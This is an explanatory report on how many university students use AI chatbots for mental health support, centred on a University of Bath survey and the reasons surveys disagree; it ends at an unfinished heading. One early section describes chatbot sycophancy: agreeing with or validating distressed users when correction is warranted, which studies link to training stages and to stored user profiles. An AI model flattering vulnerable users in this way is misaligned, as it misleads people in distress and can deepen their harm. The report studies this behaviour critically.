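# Students' use of AI chatbots for mental health support: what the research shows

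## Chatbots, student distress and what counts as support

The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that one in four of the 2,020 students surveyed at a British university had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) gives the exact share as 25.1%.

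Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound in response to a request. Most people encounter it as a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. These chatbots are built for any task and are not designed or approved as mental health services. *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026), a blog post from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, describes students taking worries about their lives to tools that companies meant for productivity.

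### How a chatbot comes to write a comforting reply

A student might tell a chatbot that she has failed a module and feels like a fraud. The reply will probably open with sympathy, followed by reassurance that many students feel this way and a few things to try. It is generated by a large language model, a program that repeatedly calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next and adds it until the reply is complete.

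Developers train such a model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Forums, novels and advice columns contain many exchanges in which people respond to distress with sympathy, so even a model at this stage can continue a sad message with a kind one, though it may also produce something unrelated. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on curated pairs of requests and good answers, and it learns to respond like an assistant. In preference training, people compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model to favour such answers. If raters prefer replies that acknowledge the feeling before giving advice, the finished chatbot will write more of them.

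The same process can go wrong through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct or challenge them. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so warmth alone does not qualify. It is reasonable for a chatbot to tell a student that failing a module hurts, but sycophantic for it to agree that she is a fraud, or that her flatmates must despise her because they went out without her.

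Chatbots' sycophancy is usually attributed to the human ratings used in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. If raters reward answers that match the user's premise, the system learns to favour agreement, and further training strengthens that tendency. This explanation is plausible, but the measurements fit it only loosely. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the more agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was warranted. One exception is relevant to emotional support. When the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, raters in one collection favoured the more validating answer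 by 23.4 points, though those in another slightly favoured the less validating one.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined when sycophancy develops during training. They took three small models whose developers publish a copy after every stage of training, and ran three tests of sycophancy on each copy. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began, as the fine-tuned copies already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained ones. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On a test made largely of personal advice questions and moral disputes, one model went from 53% sycophantic before fine-tuning to 84% after it and 88% after preference training. These models are much smaller than the ones students use. Larger commercial models that had already had preference training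 also wrote a good part of the fine-tuning examples, so preference ratings may have influenced the fine-tuned copies indirectly.

It also matters whether a model gives way to a user's initial suggestion or to a later objection. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions and found that every raw model already leaned towards an answer the user had suggested. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from the raw models but appeared in every later version. Yang and colleagues did find that raw models often backed down, but under rebuttals that escalated to reasons and citations. Exam-style questions are very different from conversations about distress, but both patterns have obvious counterparts there. A student might open with "everyone on my course hates me", or respond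 to a gentle doubt with "no, you don't understand".

A chatbot's reply can also depend on what it has stored about the user. Many assistants save a profile or past conversations and feed them to the model with each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The researchers wrote the messages to provoke agreement, so the results show how sensitive the models are, not how often real users get a bad answer. Memory spares a student who returns every week from explaining herself again, but it may also tilt the replies towards her own view.

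Companies also add safeguards for emergencies. A message about suicide, for instance, should bring up a crisis line. The clinical psychologist Tzotzoli warns in *Can AI chatbots help support your mental health?* that chatbots detect crises inconsistently.

### Chatbots built for the purpose

A purpose-built chatbot is designed specifically to give psychological support, usually with clinicians involved and with set exercises or safety rules. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) give Woebot and Wysa as examples in *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention to Use* AI-based services. These chatbots teach users about common problems, track symptoms, point people to further help and lead them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. A general-purpose chatbot can describe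 the same exercises if asked, but it has no programme to follow and will drop an exercise as soon as the user changes the subject.

Purpose-built mental health chatbots and general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT now sometimes use the same kind of technology. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, for example, evaluates a student service that runs on a large language model. The two kinds still differ in their purpose and in who is responsible for the result. Some surveys also group them together. Fan and colleagues asked 375 volunteers about "AI-based mental health services", a label that covers both Wysa and ChatGPT. Because of the differences in purpose and responsibility, evidence that a purpose-built program helps people is weak evidence about ChatGPT, even when a study puts both in the same category.

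### The help students already have

In principle, British students in difficulty can turn to many people, including friends, family and usually a tutor or lecturer who might notice that something is wrong. Universities also employ wellbeing staff. Wonkhe's *The AI guidance gap is a mental health problem* describes mental health advisers who support students in distress and remain a point of contact throughout their studies. According to an older government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Students*, 97% of higher education institutions had in-house psychological support. The counselling tends to be short. The University of Chichester's *Wellbeing Counselling Service*, for example, offers an assessment and then, in most cases, up to six sessions.

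Off campus, a GP can write prescriptions or refer a student for National Health Service (NHS) treatment. For urgent help, Tzotzoli lists the NHS 111 line, hospital emergency departments, the Samaritans by telephone, Shout by text, and Nightline, a listening service on some campuses.

Need has grown faster than this provision. *Student mental health in 2025* (Sanders and Ellingwood, 2026) reports that 18.9% of UK undergraduates in a large annual survey said they had mental health difficulties in 2025, up from 6.1% in 2017. Some of that rise may be because students are more willing to report difficulties, but Sanders and Ellingwood cite evidence that awareness and diagnosis do not explain all of the increase among young people.

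Students can wait for counselling for as long as a whole exam period, though waits vary and universities measure them differently. *King's Counselling*, an investigation by the student newspaper Roar, reported that students at King's College London waited an average of 16.7 working days between signing up and first contact with the counselling team in 2024/25, up from 11.6 the year before. The University Observer's *Campus Counselling Waitlist* reported an average wait of about 25 working days for an appointment at University College Dublin, using figures obtained under freedom of information law.

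The health service also has problems serving students who move twice a year. University Alliance (2026), a group of British universities, told an inquiry on young people's mental health that students routinely lose their place on NHS waiting lists when they move, and that people now have to be more seriously ill before crisis teams respond. Its members have an interest in who is responsible for students' care, but the point about moving is hard to dispute.

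Some obstacles to getting support would remain even if there were no waiting lists. Reviews cited by Fan and colleagues list stigma, lack of time, a wish to manage alone, and the belief that the problem is too small for a professional. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents to the Cibyl Student Mental Health Study 2026, which covers students and recent graduates, were unaware of any support from their university. Students who already have a chatbot open for an essay can avoid most of these obstacles by turning to it, whatever the quality of its answer.

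### A ladder of uses

"Mental health support" can describe very different uses of a chatbot. The examples below are invented and ordered from the least a student might ask of one to the most.

| Use | Invented example | What a good reply needs |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a symptom | Amir asks whether a racing heart can be a sign of anxiety. | Accurate facts, and a mention of when to see a doctor |
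| Asking how to cope | Beth has three exams in a week and asks how to calm down enough to sleep. | Sensible general advice |
| Venting at night | At 2am Callum types out everything his housemate has done since September. | Patience, and some doubt about a one-sided story |
| Weekly "therapy" | Dina talks to the same chatbot every Sunday and calls it her therapist. | Continuity, a plan, and attention to whether she is getting worse |
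| Writing in a crisis | Ewan writes that he does not think he can keep himself safe tonight. | Recognition of the danger, and a fast route to a person |

Sycophancy matters little for Amir but a great deal for Callum and Dina. Students also don't always stay at the same level of need. Beth's question about sleep could turn into something much more serious within a few messages.

Cibyl's respondents reported uses across much of this range. Among those who used AI for their mental health, 22% used it to find clarity or work out steps for a difficult situation, 19% to vent, 11% for coping strategies and 10% as a conversation partner. Nine people described using it to get through an acute crisis, which is a minimum because respondents had to volunteer this information.

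A survey can count any or all of these uses. If it asks about "mental health support" without defining the phrase, Amir's single query and Dina's year of Sunday use can each count as one user, though Amir may well answer no because he thinks he was only looking something up. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users, and most of the surveys behind them defined their terms differently or not at all. The team sorted the wordings into therapy, emotional support and wellness support. The choice of wording can greatly change the result. In one survey they reviewed, which asked 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 about chatbots, the figures were 23% for seeking advice, 16% for wanting a friend and 3% for emotional help or therapy.

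### Terms for reading the studies

Much of the evidence comes from cross-sectional surveys, which collect data from each participant only once. These surveys can show that students with low wellbeing use chatbots more, but not whether low wellbeing leads to chatbot use, chatbot use lowers wellbeing, or loneliness causes both.

At Bath, 9.1% of the people invited to take the survey answered it, and the annual survey that Sanders and Ellingwood analysed has a response rate of around 10%. When response rates are this low, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, though this doesn't necessarily make the results wrong. Researchers can reweight the answers to match the student body on gender or ethnicity, but not on how much people care about mental health or AI.

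An adjusted odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, after allowing for other measured differences such as age. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 40 of 100 first-years and 25 of 100 final-years use a chatbot for support, the odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75. The odds ratio before any adjustment is therefore 2, although the share of first-years who use a chatbot is only 1.6 times the share of final-years.

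A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that later differences can be attributed to the treatment. Cachia et al. (2026), for example, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to either a generative AI wellbeing app called Flourish or a waiting list. This design tests whether the app helps more than waiting, but not how it compares with support from a counsellor or a friend.

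Trials usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups. It is often given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that results from different questionnaires can be compared. If scores on an anxiety scale have a standard deviation of 10 points and the app group ends 3 points better, the effect size is 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the app group would be doing better than about 62% of the comparison group.

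## The University of Bath survey of 2,020 students

Jeffrey Lambert, an associate professor in health psychology at the University of Bath, led the study, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *JMIR Mental Health* in November 2026. *One in four students use AI for mental health support* (Waterman, 2026), an article in the University of Warwick's student newspaper, reports that the survey was open to all students. The 2,020 who took part made up 9.1% of those invited, so the researchers must have invited about 22,200.

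Students reported on the six months before they answered. The University of Bath announcement does not give the survey's dates, but papers usually spend months in peer review, so those six months probably ended well before November. The figure could easily be higher for a period that included summer exams than for one that fell mostly in the summer break. Companies also replace their chatbots often, so some students may have described models that are no longer available.

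### What the students reported

RexMolón's *IA y salud mental*, an article on a Spanish science news site, reports that 503 students had used AI for their mental health. That is 24.9% of 2,020, slightly less than the published 25.1%. The most likely explanation is that about 16 people skipped the question, since 503 is 25.1% of 2,004.

The announcement lists three purposes, which sit on quite different rungs of the ladder of uses. Students who used AI to understand their mental health may have done no more than Amir, who asked about a racing heart. Asking for advice when distressed is closer to what Beth and Callum did. Using a chatbot as a personal therapist or coach could mean a regular habit like Dina's on Sundays, or a single evening when a student told ChatGPT to act as a therapist.

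The announcement does not give the exact wording of the question behind the 25.1% figure. The university describes these students as having used generative AI "for mental health support". RexMolón describes them more loosely, as having used it for matters related to their mental health, and mentions that some were looking for information. Either way, the figure counts anyone who did this at least once in six months.

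Waterman gives a figure of 8.6% for the therapist or coach purpose. This is very probably a share of all respondents, because Waterman writes of 8.6% "of the students responding" and RexMolón describes the shares for the different purposes as percentages of everyone surveyed. That would mean about 174 students used AI in this way, roughly a third of the users. If the figure were a share of users only, it would mean about 43 students, or 2% of respondents.

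About one respondent in 12 had used a chatbot as a therapist or coach. That is far fewer than one in four, but these students were asking much more of the software than someone looking up a symptom. The University of Bath's student guide, *Thinking about using GenAI for wellbeing support*, now advises against treating AI as a therapist. But the category is broad, since a coach might help a student stick to a revision timetable, which few people would call therapy.

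### Unhappy students and typical users

More than a third of the students with very low wellbeing had used AI for mental health support, compared with a quarter of respondents overall. The typical user still may not be very unhappy, because the make-up of the users also depends on how many students have very low wellbeing.

The announcement does not give the size of that group, the wellbeing scale or the score that counted as very low, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that 20% of the 2,020 respondents (404 students) had very low wellbeing, and that 35% of them (141 students) used AI for support. The other 362 users, or 72% of all users, would come from the students with better wellbeing. Those students would be less likely to use AI for support (about 22% would), but there would be four times as many of them.

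Students with very low wellbeing had a use rate of 35%, so they would be a majority of the users only if they made up at least about 36% of all respondents. That could happen if the researchers set a generous cut-off for "very low". With a strict cut-off, the group might be 10% of respondents and only about one in seven users.

A university service designed only for students in serious distress would miss most of the chatbot users in the illustration. But students in serious distress are more likely to ask a chatbot for help, and a bad answer is likely to harm them most.

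Students with a declared disability were also more likely to report using AI for support. At British universities, this category can include long-term depression or anxiety, as well as dyslexia, autism and physical conditions, so the disability result may partly reflect the wellbeing result. Some disabled students may also use AI more for everything, including support, perhaps because it helps them with reading and writing. An odds ratio adjusted for wellbeing would help separate these explanations, but the announcement gives only the direction of the difference.

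The survey was cross-sectional, so neither comparison can establish causation. The pattern probably extends beyond Bath. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of American college students in which those with more severe symptoms were also more likely to use AI for mental health support.

### The nine in ten who did not answer

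A sample of 2,020 has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. That margin covers only chance variation in which students were picked, and it applies only if the researchers picked students at random and everyone they picked answered. But the researchers invited about 22,200 students, and about 20,200 of them did not respond.

The rate for everyone invited is an average of the rate among those who answered and the rate among those who didn't, weighted by the size of each group:

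campus rate = 0.091 × 25.1% + 0.909 × (rate among non-responders)

The first part comes to 2.3 percentage points. The rest depends on the rate among non-responders, which is unknown. The table shows what the campus rate would be under different assumptions about non-responders.

| Assumed rate among non-responders | Rate among all invited students | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 1,500 |
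| 10% | 11% | 2,500 |
| 20% | 20% | 4,500 |
| 25.1% | 25.1% | 5,600 |
| 30% | 30% | 6,600 |
| 40% | 39% | 8,600 |

The figure "one in four Bath students" is correct only if students who didn't answer the survey use chatbots for support about as much as those who did. This may be roughly true, but the survey cannot confirm it.

The figure could be wrong if users and non-users answered the survey at different rates. If 16% of the users on campus responded but only 8% of the non-users did, the overall response rate would still be about 9%, and about 25% of respondents would still be users, but the true rate on campus would be about 14%. If instead just under 6% of users and just over 11% of non-users responded, the true rate would be about 40%. Most people ignore most survey invitations, so a gap of this size between two groups of students is plausible.

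### Which way the error may run

There is good reason to think 25.1% is too high. People are more inclined to answer surveys about things they do or care about, so a student who has never considered confiding in ChatGPT may decide that the survey is meant for somebody else. This effect would be stronger if the invitation mentioned AI and mental health together, but the announcement does not describe the invitation.

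The figure could also be too low. A student who is struggling to get out of bed may not open a questionnaire. Some students may confide in a chatbot because they don't want the university to know how they are, and they may be just as reluctant to disclose this in a university survey, even an anonymous one. Others may answer the survey but not mention that they use a chatbot for support.

An earlier project at Bath gives a little evidence on who answers such surveys. *Understanding university student priorities for mental health and well‐being support* reports that 1,354 students were invited to help shape the university's wellbeing resources and 60 responded (4.4%). Participants had moderately good wellbeing, so a survey on this subject does not necessarily attract mainly unhappy people. But the project excluded students with an existing diagnosis, which would have kept out many of those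 in the worst difficulty. The sample is also far too small to support many conclusions about Lambert's 2,020 students.

Having too many or too few unhappy students in the sample could not change the overall rate much by itself. In the illustration above, 35% of students with very low wellbeing used AI for support, as did about 22% of the rest. If students with very low wellbeing made up 10% of the campus instead of 20%, the overall rate would fall only from 25% to about 24%. If they made up 30%, it would rise to about 26%. The true figure could be as low as 11% only if users were much more willing to answer the survey than equally unhappy non-users. How the researchers advertised the survey therefore matters more than whether it attracted unhappy students.

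The survey seems somewhat more likely to overestimate than to underestimate students' use of AI chatbots for mental health support, mainly because students interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. This is a judgement about how people respond to surveys, and the Bath results cannot show whether it is correct.

The finding that students with very low wellbeing use AI for support more than others is more reliable than the finding that one in four students use it. Suppose again that users were twice as likely to answer as non-users, whatever their wellbeing. The true rates in the illustration would then be about 21% among students with very low wellbeing and 13% among the rest, instead of 35% and 22%. The odds ratio between the two groups would still be about 1.9, because the extra willingness to answer inflates the odds in both groups by the same factor. The comparison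 would be misleading if one combination of traits had its own effect on who responded, for example if very unhappy students who used chatbots were especially keen to talk about it. That is possible, but it is a more specific kind of bias than the one needed to distort the overall figure.

### Whether use is rising

The 25.1% figure covers a single six-month period, and there is no earlier Bath figure to compare it with. The survey therefore cannot confirm Waterman's statement that using chatbots for wellbeing support is "becoming increasingly common", though it may well be true.

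The share of students using generative AI for support must have grown at some point, because hardly any can have done so before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The survey doesn't show whether the share was still rising, had levelled off or had started to fall when the students answered, since any of these could produce a figure of 25.1%.

Figures from elsewhere can't reliably fill the gap. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, for example, contrasts a 5% rate among 428 American students in early 2024 with 40% among the first-year applied psychology students in its own sample. But psychology students may be unusually interested in the subject, and researchers recruited the two groups differently. Changing the question alone can also change the result considerably. To measure a trend at Bath, researchers would have to ask similarly recruited students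 the same question at least twice, preferably at the same time of year.

### The researchers' cautions and the next study

The researchers note that only 9.1% of the invited students took part, and that a study at one university may not represent students across the UK. Much of the press coverage put "one in four students" in the headline without naming Bath. The university is research-intensive and in a mid-sized city, and the support there, as described in the earlier project, ranged from CBT and mindfulness to gardening. Students at a university with less support might use chatbots more, but they might also live at home and have family to talk to, so it is hard to guess whether their use would be higher or lower.

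Lambert thinks AI could do a great deal to make mental health information and support more accessible and personalised. He distinguishes this potential from the evidence on whether the tools are safe and effective, and his team lists inaccurate information, loss of privacy and poor responses in a crisis among the risks. The reported results cover who used AI and for what purpose, but not whether students who asked for advice in distress got good advice or felt better afterwards. Widespread use is weak evidence that the tools help, especially when students may otherwise have to wait several weeks for support.

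Lambert's argument for acting now does not depend on the exact percentage. He says that people are already using AI for their mental health, whether or not universities and health services are ready, and that researchers should find out where it helps and where it could do harm. Even if the true rate at Bath were 11%, about 2,500 of the invited students would have used AI this way within six months. A university planning a service would want a better estimate, but it could hardly justify ignoring the matter.

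The team is now expanding the work into a national study at several universities, covering how students use AI for mental health, the possible benefits and risks, and the implications for student support services. Including more universities will help address the concern that Bath is unusual. But if the response rate is still 9%, non-response could bias the results as much with 20,000 answers as with 2,000.

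A smaller survey with more persistent follow-up would help more. Suppose the researchers picked 400 students at random, used reminders and payments to get 280 responses, and again found that 25% were users. The margin of error would grow to about 5 points, but the rate in the full sample would have to fall between 17.5%, if none of the 120 missing students were users, and 47.5%, if all of them were. Under the same extreme assumptions, the range for the Bath survey is 2% to 93%.

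## How many students do it, and why surveys disagree

Most recent estimates of how many young people use chatbots for mental health support lie between about 3% and 40%, and at least one is much higher. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) found in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* that 2.7% of pupils in English schools had done so in the past year. In Ontario, the share was 21% of 39,761 pupils, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. With samples this large, chance could explain perhaps one percentage point of the gap. The rest must come from differences in whom the researchers asked, when they asked, and how they worded the question.

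Fordham University reports 18% among 675 students at two American institutions, and the 40% figure comes from the first-year applied psychology students mentioned earlier. A survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found nearly two-thirds under a very broad definition (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports 13.1% from a national survey by RAND, an American research institute, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.2% from a later RAND survey.

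The table lists the main surveys from the lowest result to the highest. Wording in quotation marks comes directly from the source; the rest is paraphrase.

| Source | Population and dates | Sample | What counted | Time window | Share of whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | Pupils in England, mostly 11–18; Feb–May 2025 | 24,132, in schools that agreed to take part | Accessing "AI/LLM platforms" for mental health support, offered in a list of sources | Past year | All who reached the question | 2.7% |
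| McBain and colleagues, first survey | US, ages 12–21; Feb–Mar 2025 | 1,058, from two randomly recruited panels | "Advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous | Ever | All respondents | 13.1% |
| Fordham University | College students, US; date not given | 675, at two institutions | Using AI "for mental health purposes" | Not given | All respondents | 18% |
| McBain and colleagues, second survey | US, ages 12–21; Nov 2025 | 1,009, from one randomly recruited panel | Asking a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | All respondents | 19.2% |
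| University of Ottawa | Ontario pupils, grades 4–12; May 2025–Mar 2026 | 39,761, in four school boards | Help with feelings, or advice about relationships | Not given | All respondents | 21% |
| University of Bath | Students at one British university; published Nov 2026 | 2,020 volunteers | Generative AI "for mental health support" | Past six months | All respondents | 25.1% |
| Wonkhe, on the Cibyl study | UK students and recent graduates; 2026 | 4,637; recruitment not described | Using an AI tool to help manage mental health | Current use | All respondents | 33% |
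| NPR, on the JED survey | US pupils, ages 9–17; published Oct 2026 | 5,500, in schools | Schoolwork plus either companionship or use when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Current use | All pupils or chatbot users (unclear) | Nearly two-thirds |

### RAND's two national surveys

The RAND surveys deserve the most weight because they used standing panels that recruit American households at random, so nobody could join out of interest in the topic. In the first survey, 1,058 of the 2,125 young people contacted replied, a response rate of 49.8%. In the second, 1,009 of 1,727 did (58.4%). The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% means an estimated increase from about 5.4 million users to 8.2 million.

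In November 2025 the researchers also asked users whom they had told. Most (63.3%) had told no one, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Surveys of parents about their children's use will therefore miss a lot of it or record guesses.

In the first survey, 92.7% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, and in the second, 91.7% did. But only 25.0% in the second survey chose "very helpful", while 66.7% chose "somewhat helpful". The only other option was "not helpful", so users who felt neutral may well have picked the middle answer. McBain and colleagues add that high ratings may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of their advice.

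### Did use really grow by half?

The two surveys are the best available evidence of growth, but the second did not exactly repeat the first. They were eight or nine months apart, although the second paper dates the first survey to 2024 and describes a rise over one year. According to the first paper, its fieldwork took place in February and March 2025.

The wording also changed. The first questionnaire used the term "generative AI" and the second used "AI chatbots", with Character.AI and Meta AI added to the examples. The second paper's description of the question also adds "stressed" to the list of feelings, which could affect the results a good deal. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that she asks a chatbot to prioritise her tasks when she feels overwhelmed. She might well say no to a question about being sad, angry or nervous, but yes to one that mentions stress.

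The researchers used two panels for the first survey and one for the second, and the second sample was older. After weighting, 12- to 14-year-olds made up 30% of the first sample and 20% of the second. The raw counts in the second survey imply that about 10% of that age group had used a chatbot for advice, compared with 19% of those aged 15 to 17 and 25% of those aged 18 to 21. If the second survey had had the same age mix as the first, its result would have been about 18%, so age accounts for roughly one point of the six-point rise. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rest, because the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, or somewhat more after weighting.

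The rise looks quite different at different ages. Among 18- to 21-year-olds the rate went from 22.2% to 24.1%, and the earlier figure rests on only 147 people, so this is no evidence of growth at all. The rate for the under-18s follows from the published totals. In the first survey they were 63% of the weighted sample:

13.1% = 0.37 × 22.2% + 0.63 × (rate among under-18s)

That gives about 8%, and the same calculation for November gives about 16%. School-age children therefore account for nearly all of the increase, and RAND's figures provide little evidence on whether use is growing among people old enough for university.

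Frequent use did not grow either. In the first survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the second. As a share of all respondents, monthly users went from 8.6% to 8.2%, so the whole increase in users came from people who sought advice less than once a month. Many young people may have tried it once or twice during 2025, or the word "stressed" may have brought in light users whom the earlier question missed. The survey data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Asking whether people have ever used a chatbot for advice also means that those who tried it once and gave up are still counted in later surveys.

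### The Cibyl study of UK students

Cibyl, a British student research company, has surveyed students' mental health every year since 2021. In 2026, 33% of its respondents said they used an AI tool to help manage their mental health, and 18% named a chatbot among the places they had turned to when struggling. Wonkhe gives no earlier figure for either, so these figures don't show how fast AI use has risen.

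The 33% includes a lot of fairly practical use. About 7% of all respondents used chatbots to work through a difficult situation, 6% to vent, under 4% for coping strategies and about 3% for conversation. Smaller numbers tracked their moods and triggers or kept a kind of journal.

Over the same five years, most human sources of support declined:

| Source of support | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Friends, partners and colleagues | 57% | 47% |
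| Family | 44% | 40% |
| School or university medical teams | 22% | 19% |
| Academic or teaching staff | 10% | 16% |

Cibyl surveyed different kinds of groups in 2025 and 2026, so the change in its results is weak evidence that chatbots are replacing people. The number of respondents fell from over 12,000 in 2024 to 6,685 in 2025 and 4,637 in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, graduates rose from 6% to 20% of the sample, full-time students fell from 86% to 64%, and people over 25 rose from about a quarter to nearly half.

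These changes could explain the whole decline in the use of medical teams. Suppose 22% of students used them in both years and no graduates did. With graduates at 20% of the sample, the overall figure would drop to 17.6%, below the 19% Cibyl found.

The decline for friends, partners and colleagues is harder to attribute to the change in the sample. Even if the 2021 sample had contained nobody over 25, older respondents would have to name these people about 20 points less often than younger ones to produce a 10-point fall. That gap seems large, since older respondents are more likely to have a partner and colleagues. The change in the sample would be expected to lower the figure for academic staff, because graduates have fewer lecturers to confide in, so the 6-point rise may be larger among current students.

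The baseline is also unusual. Accenture's *Solitary Students* (2021) describes a survey of more than 12,000 students during pandemic restrictions, when 55% felt lonely daily or weekly and 45% had been avoiding socialising. Those conditions could have made students rely on friends more or less than usual. The share of respondents reporting recent difficulties also fell from 75% in 2025 to 67% in 2026. If fewer people are struggling, fewer will name any source of support.

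### "How do you use AI?" or "Where did you get support?"

Cibyl's results depended heavily on the question. In the same year, 33% of respondents reported using AI to manage their mental health, but 18% of the same respondents named a chatbot among the places they had turned to for support.

Okechukwu and colleagues think something similar lowered their result. Many researchers ask how people use AI and include mental health among the possible uses, but the Oxford team asked pupils where they had got mental health support and listed AI among options that ranged from websites to specialist services. A pupil would tick AI only if she thought that she had sought mental health support and that the chatbot had provided it. Someone who had asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend would probably not tick it, though she would have counted as a user in Ontario, where relationship advice was included.

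Two surveys of British teenagers can therefore seem to contradict each other. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity, found a rate about nine times as high as the Oxford survey's, according to California Insider's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*.

Surveys of adults also disagree this much. Bodner and colleagues list two American surveys from December 2025, both described as nationally representative and conducted within ten days of each other. George Mason University asked about using AI to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and 53.6% reported doing so. The Bipartisan Policy Center asked about using it for help with mental health or wellbeing, and 15% reported doing so. The mention of stress probably explains part of the gap, but the samples were small, with 507 and 1,000 respondents respectively, and may have differed in other ways.

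### Ever, monthly or daily

Someone who asked a chatbot about anxiety once, two years ago, counts as a user in an "ever" survey but not in a past-year one. How much this matters depends on how many users are occasional, which can be worked out from RAND's second survey. All shares below are weighted percentages of the same 1,009 respondents.

| Definition of a user | Share of 12- to 21-year-olds |
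|---|---|
| Has ever asked for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| Asks at least monthly | 8.2% |
| Asks at least weekly | 3.2% |
| Asks daily or almost daily | 1.1% |

A headline writer could fairly report either "one in five" or "one in a hundred" from this survey. But when comparing surveys from 2025, the difference between "ever" and "past year" probably matters less than it will for later surveys, because so much of the use was recent.

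### All students or only those who use AI

Some surveys report a share of AI users, which is always higher than the share of everyone. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, for instance, reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. To turn such a figure into a share of the whole population, multiply it by the proportion of people who use AI:

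share of everyone = share of AI users × proportion who use AI

*Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) used a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates, 95% of whom used AI in some way, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Near universal’ student AI use leading to ‘polarised views’* (2026). If a round 30% of undergraduates who use AI turned to chatbots for mental health support, that would be 28.5% of all undergraduates, so the two shares are nearly the same for this group.

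The difference between a percentage of users and a percentage of everyone matters much more for children. NPR reports that a survey by Common Sense Media, an online safety group, found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot. If 48% have used one and 30% of those users bring it a worry, that is about 14% of the age group. This estimate assumes that children who use AI are as likely as adult users to bring it a worry, which may be wrong.

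A share of all teenagers can also be converted into a share of chatbot users. The Pew Research Center found that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*. Another Pew report, cited by McBain and colleagues, found that 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds had ever used a chatbot. So 12% of teenagers is about 19% of teenage chatbot users, and either number would be accurate if labelled properly.

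### Younger pupils and young adults

Age explains a good part of the gap between the Oxford and RAND results. The English pupils' average age was 14, and more than half were between 11 and 14. RAND's sample included people up to age 21, and the oldest respondents were the heaviest users.

A fairer comparison would use only the under-18s in RAND's first survey, which took place at almost the same time as the Oxford one. Their rate was about 8%, compared with 2.7% in England, which makes the difference threefold rather than sevenfold (19.2% against 2.7%). The Oxford survey's framing of the question, the shorter time window and any real difference between the two countries could plausibly account for most of the remaining gap.

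### Random samples and volunteers

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* covers American adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel, whose members sign up to take surveys. About a third of them used AI more than once a week to discuss or manage their mental health. In RAND's randomly recruited sample, about 3% used it for this at least once a week. The RAND respondents were younger and the questions were different, but a tenfold gap suggests that people who join online panels are unusual. They probably spend more time online than most people, and perhaps more time using AI.

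Bodner and colleagues found a similar pattern across the surveys they reviewed. The average rate of use was 19% where researchers had verified respondents' identities and 35.8% in the other surveys. They worry that automated programs fill in some online questionnaires, which may explain part of the difference. But only five surveys had checked identities, and four of those gave results between 5% and 16%. The fifth, with 107 community members, gave 47% and pulled the average up.

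School surveys avoid some of these problems. Pupils answer during the school day, which means few take part because they care about AI. But they can still drop out, and a quarter of the 32,102 English pupils who agreed to take part never reached the question about chatbots.

### The 27% estimate

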